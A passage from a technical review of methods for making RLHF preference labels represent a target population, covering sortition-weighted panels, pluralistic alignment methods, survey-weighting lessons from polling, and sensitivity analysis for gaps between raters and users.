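Sana, Wu and Wells applied a correction to real preference labels in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a preprint from February 2026. Sortition is how organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members. They draw lots among volunteers, but only allow groups that satisfy demographic quotas. Sana and colleagues did the same with 1,394 raters from PRISM, using quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status based on the US adult population. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 raters.

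Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the *Hard Panel*, they drew one panel of 145 people and discarded everyone else's labels. For the *Soft Panel*, they kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn, so someone with a 30% chance counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. In both cases, they also divided each person's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied. They prove that the Soft Panel's training loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

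The quotas apply to one trait at a time, so, as with raking, the panel can still have the wrong mix of trait combinations.

They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. For comparison, they trained one model on data from the whole pool without weights and another on data from the 230 people in PRISM's census-matched American sample. They tested the models against a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behaviour from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions by how well they followed the principles. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in random order.

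The Hard Panel model beat the whole-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons (95% interval 60.2–63.4%), and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0% (50.6–53.4%). A rate of 50% would mean no difference. The score in the table is how many of the four other models a model beat, on average. The fourth column is calculated from the size of each dataset and the number of training steps.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score |
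| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No further training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

### Why the Hard Panel may have won

The gap between the two panels is hard to explain by demographics. Both are meant to represent the same population, and the Soft Panel has almost ten times as many raters. If demographic balance had produced the Hard Panel's advantage, the Soft Panel should have had a similar one.

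Repetition could explain part of the gap. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so the smaller datasets were repeated many more times, and the trained models with less repetition scored lower. The starting model couldn't yet behave like an assistant, and training on the same good answers 20 times may have taught it to do so more thoroughly, regardless of who chose them.

Sana and colleagues partly tested this by retraining the Hard Panel model for 2,200 steps, which changed its parameters about as much as training had changed the whole-pool model's. They shortened the training on the American sample in the same way, and the order of the models stayed the same. But the Hard Panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times, compared with twice for the whole-pool model. Training a model on data from 145 randomly chosen raters would have separated the effect of the quotas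 from that of the small dataset, but they did not do this.

They suggest that the Hard Panel beat the American sample because their lottery gives people from scarce groups a fair chance of selection and treats demographically identical people equally. But the lottery has these properties before the draw, and training used only one panel, a fixed set of 145 people. Another panel from the same lottery could have produced a noticeably different model. The confidence intervals don't capture this because they only show how much the results vary between test questions.

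Only 56 of the 145 people on this "American" panel came from PRISM's United States study, while 27 came from the British study and the rest from other countries. A developer who treats the panel as a sample of American opinion has to assume that a British or Mexican rater would label like an American of the same age, religion and education. Sana and colleagues accepted this compromise because restricting the lottery to Americans would have left them with too few people. The panel still did better than the 230 actual Americans on a test of American principles, winning 57.6% of comparisons. Its quotas covered four more traits than the American sample's, which might have helped. The test may also mostly reward good answers and depend little on who the raters were.

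The choice of judge also raises doubt, because GPT-5.2 ranked the answers and no Americans rated them. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, but this shows only that it is consistent. It also slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 53.7% of the time. This preference is far too small to explain the Hard Panel's 61.8%, but it could explain the Soft Panel's 52.0% if that model's answers were longer in about three quarters of its comparisons with the whole-pool model.

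The Soft Panel also differs from the whole-pool model in two ways. It weights people by demographics, and it gives prolific raters no extra influence. The whole-pool model weights every comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons have more influence. Either change could explain the two-point improvement. Training a third model on the whole pool, with each rater counting equally, would have shown which one mattered.

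*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the later version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds a second preference dataset and tests other panel sizes and weighting formulas. It is more cautious, calling the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when choosing a panel means throwing away much better data.

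In February, Sana and colleagues had concluded that enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences was better than correcting for a lack of it afterwards. Their experiment didn't test that, because both panels reused labels that Kirk and colleagues had already collected. The second dataset suggests a trade-off, since discarding raters balances the pool better but can remove the most useful labels.

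### Using less demographic information

Most preference datasets don't record raters' age, religion or education, so neither copying nor sortition would work on them. Several newer methods use other information.

*Graph-Preference Learning*, also from ICML 2026, uses connections between raters to correct for uneven recruitment. When a project recruits through social networks, institutions or online platforms, well-connected people are more likely to hear about it, so their communities are over-represented. If someone with 20 contacts is ten times as likely to be recruited as someone with two, a simple correction would give the better-connected person a tenth of the other's weight. The paper's method also adjusts each person's influence, using information about these relationships, so that the pooled preferences better match a chosen target population.

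In tests on simulated networks and language-model preference data, Graph-Preference Learning recovered the intended population's preferences more accurately than standard training. It also reduced differences in performance between language groups. To use it, however, developers would need to know how their raters are connected, which ordinary preference datasets don't record. They would also have to describe the target population, because these connections don't determine whose preferences should count.

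*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, uses only pairwise comparisons. It defines a group as everyone who ranks the same response first, and aims for the system to produce each response about as often as people rank it first. But pairwise comparisons don't reveal how large these groups are.

Suppose that 50% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 20% rank them C, B, A. Then A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and each beats C 80% of the time. The results would be the same if 30% ranked them A, B, C, 50% ranked them B, A, C, and 20% ranked them C, A, B. So with the same comparison results, A could be the favourite of 50% of people or of 30%.

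The comparisons do give an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each alternative, so that group's share of the population can't be larger than A's lowest winning percentage. In the example, the limits are 50% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. Kim and colleagues divide each limit by their sum, so the system produces A and B about 42% of the time each and C about 17% of the time. This protects every group from a very bad outcome when nobody knows the real population. They also prove that, with M possible responses, no method based on such comparisons can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is a fifth when there are ten responses.

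One study tested a correction method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group received 49% of its proportional share with this method and none with standard RLHF, which always recommended the most popular film. However, 60% of people preferred the method's recommendation to a random film, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

With language models, the gains were smaller. When 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, the worst-served group received 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to simulate groups with different tastes in style and expertise. The worst-served group's percentage rose from 38% to 50% for style and from 13% to 14% for expertise.

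These shares describe the people who made the comparisons. If 80% of the raters prefer A but only half of the users do, the method will produce A 80% of the time. A developer could weight the comparisons first, but would need the demographic information that the method was meant to avoid. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* has the same limitation. Its method trains a set of reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. It does this without information about who the annotators are, so it preserves any imbalance in the pool along with their disagreements.

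### Learning from a few new people

A developer can also ask members of the target population for a few labels and use the original raters to make those labels go further. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their reward model for person h is

r_h(y) = w_h1 × φ_1(y) + w_h2 × φ_2(y) + … + w_hd × φ_d(y)

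Each φ measures some quality of a response, such as how detailed it is, and each w is how much this person values that quality. The developer learns both the qualities and each rater's weights by training on the original raters' comparisons. For a new person, the developer keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons.

This relaxes two of the conditions for transport. The new people supply their own labels, so the developer doesn't have to assume that raters with the same age and education would label as they do. The rater pool also doesn't have to include every kind of person, but it must be varied enough for training to discover the qualities that new people care about. If no rater reacted to how a response treats religion, the model may have no φ for it, and no choice of weights would supply the missing φ.

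Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 raters whose choices depended on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well a response followed instructions. They then adapted the reward model to three new simulated users, using 10 to 90 comparisons from each. When the raters had broadly similar tastes, adapting the model hardly helped two of the new users, because they usually agreed with the average, but it clearly helped the third, whose tastes were more unusual. When the raters had opposing tastes, their labels contradicted one another, so an ordinary reward model did no better than chance for the new users, while the adaptable model did about as well as it had when the raters' tastes were similar.

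In another test, Barreto and colleagues used eight existing reward models in place of people. Each took a turn as the new user while the other seven served as raters. Given enough comparisons, the adapted model matched or beat the ordinary one. The researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The eight reward models had also learned from pooled human labels, so each may behave more like an average of many people than like one person.

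Adapting to individuals doesn't by itself give an answer for a population, but a developer could get one by fitting weights for a random sample of users and combining their scores or votes. Freedman (2026) proposes a similar method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Compact reward models of individual people vote as a jury on candidate responses, and the developer fits weights for new annotators as society's values change. Collecting 30 comparisons from each of a thousand randomly chosen users would produce 30,000 labels, which a large company could afford. But the vote would represent users only if those who agreed to take part resembled those who declined.

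With a smaller budget, the developer has to decide whose labels to buy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) presents a method that estimates how much each possible comparison would improve predictions for different people, and can give extra weight to a chosen subgroup. In tests with personas, models trained on the labels this method selected predicted preferences better than models trained on the same number of randomly selected labels, including for personas that were not in the training data.

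Users' ordinary behaviour comes from the target population itself and seems a cheaper source of labels, but most users never rate a response, and a missing rating doesn't mean dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects for some responses attracting more feedback than others. Some users also give more feedback than others, which is a separate problem, and a developer would have to correct for both.

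### Tests against the target population's own labels

None of these corrections has passed a test against labels from a sample of the people it was meant to represent. PAIR's population and the reward-feature model's new users were simulated. The film rankings came from real people, but the same people were both the rater pool and the target population. Sana and colleagues came closer, because real Americans had voted on the 75 principles, but they used a language model to determine which answers followed those principles. The PRISM team could have obtained human test labels by setting aside some members of its American sample.

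*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did use labels from the target population, but to compare sources of labels rather than to test a weighting method. The target population for each post was the group the post was about, such as Muslims, women or Black Americans. The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific and collected six toxicity ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed, outsiders were more often the ones who called the post toxic, except on posts about Asian people, where group members more often did.

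They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different labels and measured how often it matched the group's verdict on 669 new posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of all six raters | 74.9% |
| Group members only | 75.2% |

Using group members' labels instead of outsiders' raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or about 19 posts. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this gain could be partly due to chance. The last two rows differ by two posts, so pooling the labels worked about as well as using only group members' labels, at least when group members made up half of the raters. Weighting the outsiders' labels by age or education could not have replaced the group members' labels, because no outsider belongs to the group and the overlap condition therefore fails.

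The gain may be small partly because of how Suvarna and colleagues designed the test. They asked everyone whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so outsiders estimated the group's reaction instead of giving their own. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, asking about other people's reactions roughly halved the gaps between groups. The test labels also came from only three group members per post, which makes them noisy. Finally, the test measured accuracy, which barely changed in the PAIR experiment even when the predicted probabilities were clearly wrong. Comparing predicted probabilities with the share of group members who found each post toxic might have shown a larger difference.

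*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also used real people's answers, but to survey questions about values rather than preference or safety. It compared two ways of making a language model answer like a given demographic group, and checked the results against the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning the model on text from the group matched the share of people who gave each answer more closely than prompting it with a persona did, but was worse at matching which answers went together. Neither method got those patterns right. A model could therefore correctly predict that half of a population objects to one kind of reply and half to another, but be wrong about whether the same people object to both.

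## What if raters differ from users in ways nobody recorded?

Weighting by recorded traits relies on exchangeability, the assumption that raters and users who share those traits would, on average, give the same labels. But people choose whether to become raters, and whatever leads them to do so may also affect how they judge.

If people either have an unrecorded trait or lack it, the gap it causes between raters and users with the same recorded traits is

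gap = (share of raters with the trait − share of users with it) × (share of people with the trait who say "unsafe" − share of people without it who do)

Suppose that 40% of users think offensive speech should never be restricted, but only 20% of raters with the same recorded traits do. If 30% of people with this view and 70% of everyone else would call a post unsafe, then 62% of raters and 54% of users would call it unsafe. The gap of 8 percentage points is the difference in how common the view is (20% − 40% = −0.2) times the difference in how often people with and without the view would call the post unsafe (30 − 70 = −40 points).

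Raters may differ from users in several unrecorded traits. People who use chatbots every day are probably more willing to accept tasks about them. Someone who hates reading long answers may quit after one session, and Anthropic's choice to keep its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers would have favoured patient people. Heavy internet users may have grown used to insults. SSRS, a survey company, says people who volunteer for online surveys differ from the public in media use, shopping habits, life satisfaction and altruism, among other things. SSRS has a financial interest in this claim because it sells a method for correcting such samples, but independent evidence also suggests such differences.

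### Attitudes and toxicity labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts, including one complaining that there is no white history month, were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. One set, called the racist beliefs scale, measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

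The table shows how much of the variation between raters each trait explains, calculated from the published correlations and effect sizes.

| Trait | Raters who found the anti-Black posts more offensive | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | Those with lower scores | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Those with higher scores | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted speech | Those with lower scores | 16% |
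| Politics | Liberals | 14% |
| Gender | Women | 2–3% |
| Race | Black raters | 1% |

A pool could match the public on gender and race and still differ widely from it in the attitudes that matter most for these posts. Race explains so little partly because only 13% of the participants were Black.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 1.7–6.2% that demographics explained in DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE. Sap and colleagues averaged each rater's scores over five posts, which removes some of the randomness in single labels. The racist beliefs scale also covers much the same subject as the posts, and people answered it after rating them, so their ratings could have influenced their answers. In a second study, 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post and a single question to measure each attitude. Raters with higher racist beliefs scores again found anti-Black posts less offensive,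 but the association looked much weaker.

The same attitude can make raters stricter about some texts and more lenient about others. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (correlation −0.37), but found posts with swearing more offensive (0.17). A pool with too few conservatives would therefore exaggerate the public's objections to prejudice and understate its objections to swearing. Making every label stricter or more lenient would fix one of these errors but worsen the other.

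Sap and colleagues also looked for these attitudes in Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings given by people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and it doesn't show what the people who labelled the detector's training data believed.

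Attitudes should matter less when raters apply detailed guidelines, which greatly increased agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Sap and colleagues instead asked raters for their personal perceptions without defining toxicity, as a company would if it wanted to know what its users think.

### Panels of volunteers

Pollsters have long had to correct samples of people who chose to take part, and they can sometimes check the corrected figures against the truth. In 2016 Pew Research Center bought more than 10,000 interviews from each of three online panels that anyone could join. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, such as the share of people who smoke, own a tablet or voted in 2014.

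Without weighting, the panels were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced the error only to 7.6 points, perhaps partly because the panel companies had already filled demographic quotas. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity reduced it to about 6.2. The best procedure removed only about 30% of the original error, leaving 6 points.

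The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Mercer and colleagues compared raking with two other methods, alone and in combination. One uses weights based on the estimated odds of being in the panel. The other, matching, pairs each member of a representative sample with the most similar panellist and discards the unmatched panellists. No method or combination beat plain raking by more than 0.3 points. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error after raking stayed at 6.3 points because the extra people differed from the public in the same ways as the first 2,000.

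The political traits helped most with questions about politics. Weighting on both political and demographic traits cut the average error on political engagement from 22.3 to 10.6 points, but the political traits slightly worsened the estimates for personal finances. A few large errors inflate the overall average. Before weighting, the estimate for voting in 2014 was off by 32 points and the one for volunteering by 29, while half of the 24 benchmark estimates were off by less than 4.

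Rating projects that recruit through Prolific, such as PRISM and HUMAINE, closely resemble Pew's panels. Their participants sign up for paid online tasks, and researchers then try to match the sample to the public on demographics. However, Pew's benchmarks are facts about people's lives, while labels are judgements about particular texts. For example, people who volunteer for charities may be more likely to join a panel but no stricter when rating chatbots.

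### A successful correction

In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, 345,858 people answered polls on Microsoft's Xbox games console. Of these respondents, 65% were under 30 and 93% were men, although men made up only 47% of the electorate. Their raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues corrected these polls in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), using multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and took the size of each group from the 2008 exit polls. Their estimate for the day before the election was 0.6 points from the result. They did the analysis after the election but used only information available beforehand.

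Adjusting the Xbox survey for demographics alone would not have been enough. After the first televised debate, Democrats became less willing to answer than Republicans of the same age, sex, race and education. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that with only demographic adjustment, Barack Obama's support therefore seemed to plunge, as it did in ordinary polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, most of the plunge disappeared. The Xbox users had stated their party and ideology when they registered, so the debate could not have changed those answers.

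A rating project that lasts for months could have the same problem. If a news story about a harmful chatbot led worried people to avoid rating tasks, the pool would appear to become more lenient even though nobody had changed their mind. Recording raters' attitudes at sign-up would let the developer detect this.

This correction is harder to apply to chatbot raters. Past vote is an excellent predictor of the next vote, and exit polls show how common each past vote is, but nobody has published figures on how many chatbot users preferred each kind of answer last year. The Xbox sample was also so large that even the part Gelman and colleagues analysed included more than 5,000 women, while a pool of 104 raters with the same imbalance would include about seven.

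### When a small link spoils a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average:

pool average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population, n is the number in the pool, and σ is the standard deviation of the labels the whole population would give. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation between being in the pool and the label a person would give, and it averages zero under random sampling.

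Using a large survey about the 2016 election, Meng estimated a correlation ρ of about −0.005 between responding to the survey and voting for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had responded with the same correlation and the population were evenly split, the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people typically has an error of the same size.

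ρ is hard to interpret for a rater pool because the pool includes so few of the users. Suppose half of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users would call a reply unsafe, but 58% of its 1,000 raters do. Then ρ is only about 0.00015. A ratio is easier to interpret. Users who would say "unsafe" were 58/42, or about 1.38, times as likely as the others to become raters. If this ratio and the users' opinions stay the same, the error stays at 8 percentage points however many users the chatbot gains.

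A developer can't estimate ρ from the pool alone, because everyone in it has joined. Pollsters can calculate it once the election result is known. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the weighted estimates of three surveys with the government's count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

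| Survey | Responses per round | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | Panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4 points |

Bradley and colleagues convert each survey's error into a *bias-adjusted effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people who would typically give an error that large. For Delphi–Facebook in April 2021, it was less than 10. This number is roughly σ², the variance of answers in the population, divided by the square of the error. A pool that is 8 points off on an evenly divided item is therefore equivalent to 0.25/0.08², or about 39 random users, regardless of how many raters it contains. The effective sample size usually calculated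 for a weighted pool reflects uneven weights but ignores bias.

Part of Delphi–Facebook's error came from traits it could have adjusted for. It didn't weight by education or race, and its sample had too few people without degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship affected both who answered the surveys and who got vaccinated.

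Ratings that users volunteer inside a chatbot or on a public comparison site resemble the two big surveys, because they come in huge numbers from people who chose to respond. Axios–Ipsos did better mainly because of how it recruited people. Its weights were fairly even, so weighting can't have improved its results much.

### How large a gap would change the verdict?

These surveys can't tell a developer how far a particular set of labels is off, but the developer can calculate how large a gap would overturn a conclusion. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, start by giving the failure of exchangeability a size:

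u(a, W) = E(Y_a | W, S=1) − E(Y_a | W, S=0)

For safety labels, u is how much more often raters with traits W would call item a unsafe than users with the same traits. Exchangeability means that u is zero. If it isn't, the right answer is

E(Y_a | S=0) = corrected estimate − average of u over the target population

The developer can't calculate u from the data, so the procedure is to try different values:

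1. Correct the pool for the recorded traits in the usual way.
2. Assume a gap for each recorded group.
3. Average the gaps in the target population's proportions and subtract the result from the corrected estimate.
4. Repeat with larger gaps until the conclusion changes.

Suppose the corrected share who call a reply unsafe is 58%. If raters are 5 points stricter than users with the same recorded traits, the true share is 53%, which is still a majority. The majority holds for any average gap below 8 points. If half of users are under 40 and half are over, gaps of 12 points in the younger half and 2 in the older half average 7, leaving a 51% majority. A gap confined to a group that makes up 30% of users would have to reach 27 points to reverse the verdict. If raters are more lenient than users, the true share is above 58%.

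The 8-point figure does not account for sampling error. If the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 62%, so a gap of 4 points is enough to bring 50% inside the interval.

Dahabreh and colleagues warn that subtracting a gap works best for outcomes without upper or lower limits. If 5% of a group call an item unsafe, subtracting 8 points gives an impossible −3%. One way to avoid this is to assume that users' odds of saying "unsafe" are a fixed fraction of raters' odds. With a fraction of 0.72, 58% becomes 50% and 5% becomes 3.7%.

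They tried their method on a trial of the drug peginterferon for chronic hepatitis C, using one treatment centre as the study and another as the target population. The outcome was patients' platelet count after nine months. The drug's estimated effect in the second centre would have changed direction only if its effect on similar patients had differed between the centres by at least 25 to 30 units, a little under half the standard deviation of platelet counts before treatment. Differences between the centres in untreated patients' outcomes did not affect this threshold, because they cancel out.

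Likewise, a comparison of two replies is off only by the difference between the gaps between raters and users on each reply. If raters are 8 points stricter than users about one reply and 2 points stricter about the other, the difference between the shares of people who call each reply unsafe is off by 6 points.

### Traits recorded only for the raters

Sometimes a developer knows a trait for every rater but doesn't know how common it is among users. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) shows that the developer then has to guess only the trait's average among users, because they can estimate from the rater pool how the trait affects labels.

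For example, suppose that weighting by the shared traits gives the same 58%, and that 30% of the weighted raters oppose any limits on offensive speech. Of these, 37% call the reply unsafe, compared with 67% of the others. If v is the share of users who oppose limits, the estimate for users is

67% − 30 points × v

If v, the share of users who oppose limits, is 20%, the estimate is 61%. If v is 50%, the estimate is 52%. The verdict changes only if v is above 57%. It is easier to argue about v than about an 8-point gap of unknown origin, because surveys about free speech may already give a plausible range for v.

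Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate over the plausible range, so that readers who know more about the population can pick their own value. They also found in simulations that weighting by the shared traits first can remove part of the error caused by the missing trait. For instance, if older people are more likely to oppose limits, matching the users' ages also brings the pool closer to the users' views on speech. The formula above assumes that opponents and supporters of limits differ by 30 points in every recorded group. That may be unrealistic for yes-or-no labels, so the paper also gives versions based on odds and ratios.

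*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) applies sensitivity analysis to weighting. If a trait was recorded in the sample but not in the population, the researcher assumes a population share for it, adds that share to the totals the weights must match, and reweights the sample. Methods such as raking don't require knowing how the trait combines with age or education. If the trait wasn't recorded in the sample either, the researcher has to assume two numbers instead of one.

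### Groups with no raters at all

All these methods need raters who resemble the users in question. If a group is missing from the pool, a developer can still calculate the most extreme results its members could produce.

Suppose that 10% of users don't speak English and the pool has no such raters. Among the other 90%, the corrected share who would call the reply unsafe is 58%. If none of the missing group would call it unsafe, the share of all users is 0.9 × 58%, or 52%. If they all would, it is 62%. The verdict is therefore "unsafe" whatever the missing users think.

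The range is always as wide as the missing group's share of users. With 58% among the users the pool covers, the limits are 46% and 66% if 20% of users are missing, so the verdict is uncertain. It is certain only if fewer than about 14% are missing.

These limits also assume that the estimate for the covered users is right. If raters are stricter than the users they represent and 10% of users are missing, the worst-case verdict holds only up to a gap of about 2.4 points between raters and those users, compared with 8 points if no users are missing.

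A developer can narrow the range by assuming that the missing group is no more extreme than any recorded group. If the recorded groups' shares run from 40% to 75%, the limits for all users become 56% and 60%. But that assumption could easily fail for people whose language and culture differ from every rater's. The mean strength of a preference has no worst-case limits unless the scale has a maximum and a minimum, because a few missing people could care enormously.

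### Is the size of the gap just guesswork?

Whoever runs a sensitivity analysis chooses how large a gap between raters and users to assume, so the method can seem able to produce any answer. Dahabreh and colleagues expect some readers to dislike getting a range instead of a single estimate. They reply that when exchangeability fails, the data don't contain enough information for a single estimate, and that reporting one would hide the uncertainty.

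The choice of gap can also be based on data. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest looking at how much outcomes vary between recorded subgroups and between studies. A developer can leave each recorded trait out of the weights in turn and see how far the estimate moves. In the lynching conversation from DICES, weighting by ethnicity moved the share who said "unsafe" by almost 11 points, and weighting by gender moved it by 0.3. An unrecorded trait that mattered as much as ethnicity did there would overturn the verdict in the invented 58% example, but one that mattered as little as gender would not. The actual estimate for that conversation was 48%, so its verdict would flip if raters were just over 2 points more lenient than users.

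Benchmarks based only on demographics can understate how much an unrecorded trait might matter. In Sap and colleagues' study, race and gender explained 1–3% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts. If they had recorded only those two traits, an unrecorded one that explained 26% would have seemed implausible. They recommend collecting raters' attitudes along with demographics, and their second study used only one question for each attitude. A few such questions would show how strongly an attitude can affect the labels, even if nobody knows how common those attitudes are among users.

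Survey errors provide another benchmark. In Pew's panels, the average error left after demographic weighting was 7.6 points, which would reduce the 58% share to just above half. A corrected share of 75% would still be a majority even after subtracting Delphi–Facebook's 17-point error.

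## Would the same person give the same label as a paid rater and as a user?

Weighting raters doesn't correct for the effects of the situation in which they gave their labels. Suppose a developer recruits a perfect random sample of users, pays them and gives them written guidelines. Of these people, 58% call a reply unsafe, but only 50% would have objected if the reply had appeared in their own conversation. The sample is representative, but external consistency has failed because the rating task changed people's answers. If the task raises every group's rate of unsafe labels by 8 percentage points, a correctly weighted average is still 8 points too high.

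### How rating differs from using a chatbot

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) paid participants $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They followed detailed instructions adapted from Anthropic's, and the prompts were written by other people. A chatbot user asks their own question, usually sees one answer, and has no instructions for judging it.

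Outsiders can miss what matters to the user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and rate the conversation. Three outsiders then rated some of the same conversations "as if they were the users". One user, excited about moving out west, gave the chat 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. Users preferred conversations in which the system's style seemed close to their own, but outsiders' ratings of that closeness were not clearly related to the users' own ratings. The outsiders also agreed little with one another, so noise explains part of the mismatch.

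*Substance over Style* (2025) reports a similar problem with coaching chatbots. Three experts rated 155 conversations using the same questions the users had answered. Experts and users agreed most on relatively objective questions about goal setting, and least on questions about motivational interviewing, a counselling style meant to draw out people's own reasons to change.

The gap may be smaller for overall quality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), outsiders rated responses to 100 prompts from PRISM. Those who read the responses gave scores that averaged within half a point, on a 100-point scale, of the prompt writers' scores. But similar averages don't show that both groups liked the same responses. If the prompt writers scored two responses 80 and 40 and the outsiders scored them 40 and 80, both averages would be 60.

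Broukhim and colleagues also randomly assigned raters to read the responses or hear them, so the two groups should have had similar traits. Readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Noise can't easily explain such low agreement, because two panels of about nine people who judged alike would agree on roughly 78 prompts if the differences between paired responses were as reliable as the ratings themselves. Labels from people who read answers may therefore be a poor guide to what users of a voice assistant prefer.

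People may also answer differently because they know what the labels are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a learning system the norms they wanted it to have.

Raters also judge advice before anyone has acted on it, as do users who click "thumbs up" straight away. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The models trained on immediate feedback scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on later ratings and on true utility, a measure of how much the user benefited.

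### People who contradict themselves

People don't always give the same label twice, even when the situation hasn't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants redid some of their comparisons three days later. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally found that response much better and 59% when slightly better. So if someone's labels as a rater and as a user match only two thirds of the time, the change of situation may have had no effect.

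Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many labels express preferences at all, and they place labels on a spectrum. *Non-attitudes*, at one end, are answers from people who have no opinion but have to choose something. *Constructed preferences* are judgements people form on the spot from whatever stands out, so they carry some information but can change with the context. *Genuine preferences* are at the other end, though even these can be weakly formed. A fourth category, *measurement artifacts*, covers labels that reflect a problem with the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale.

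They propose four checks for telling these apart.

| Check | What the developer compares |
| --- | --- |
| Over time | The same rater's labels for the same item on different occasions |
| Framing | Labels for items that mean the same but use different words |
| Order | Labels for the same two responses in opposite orders |
| Across items | Labels for different items that involve the same value |

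None of these would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer means "informative".

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

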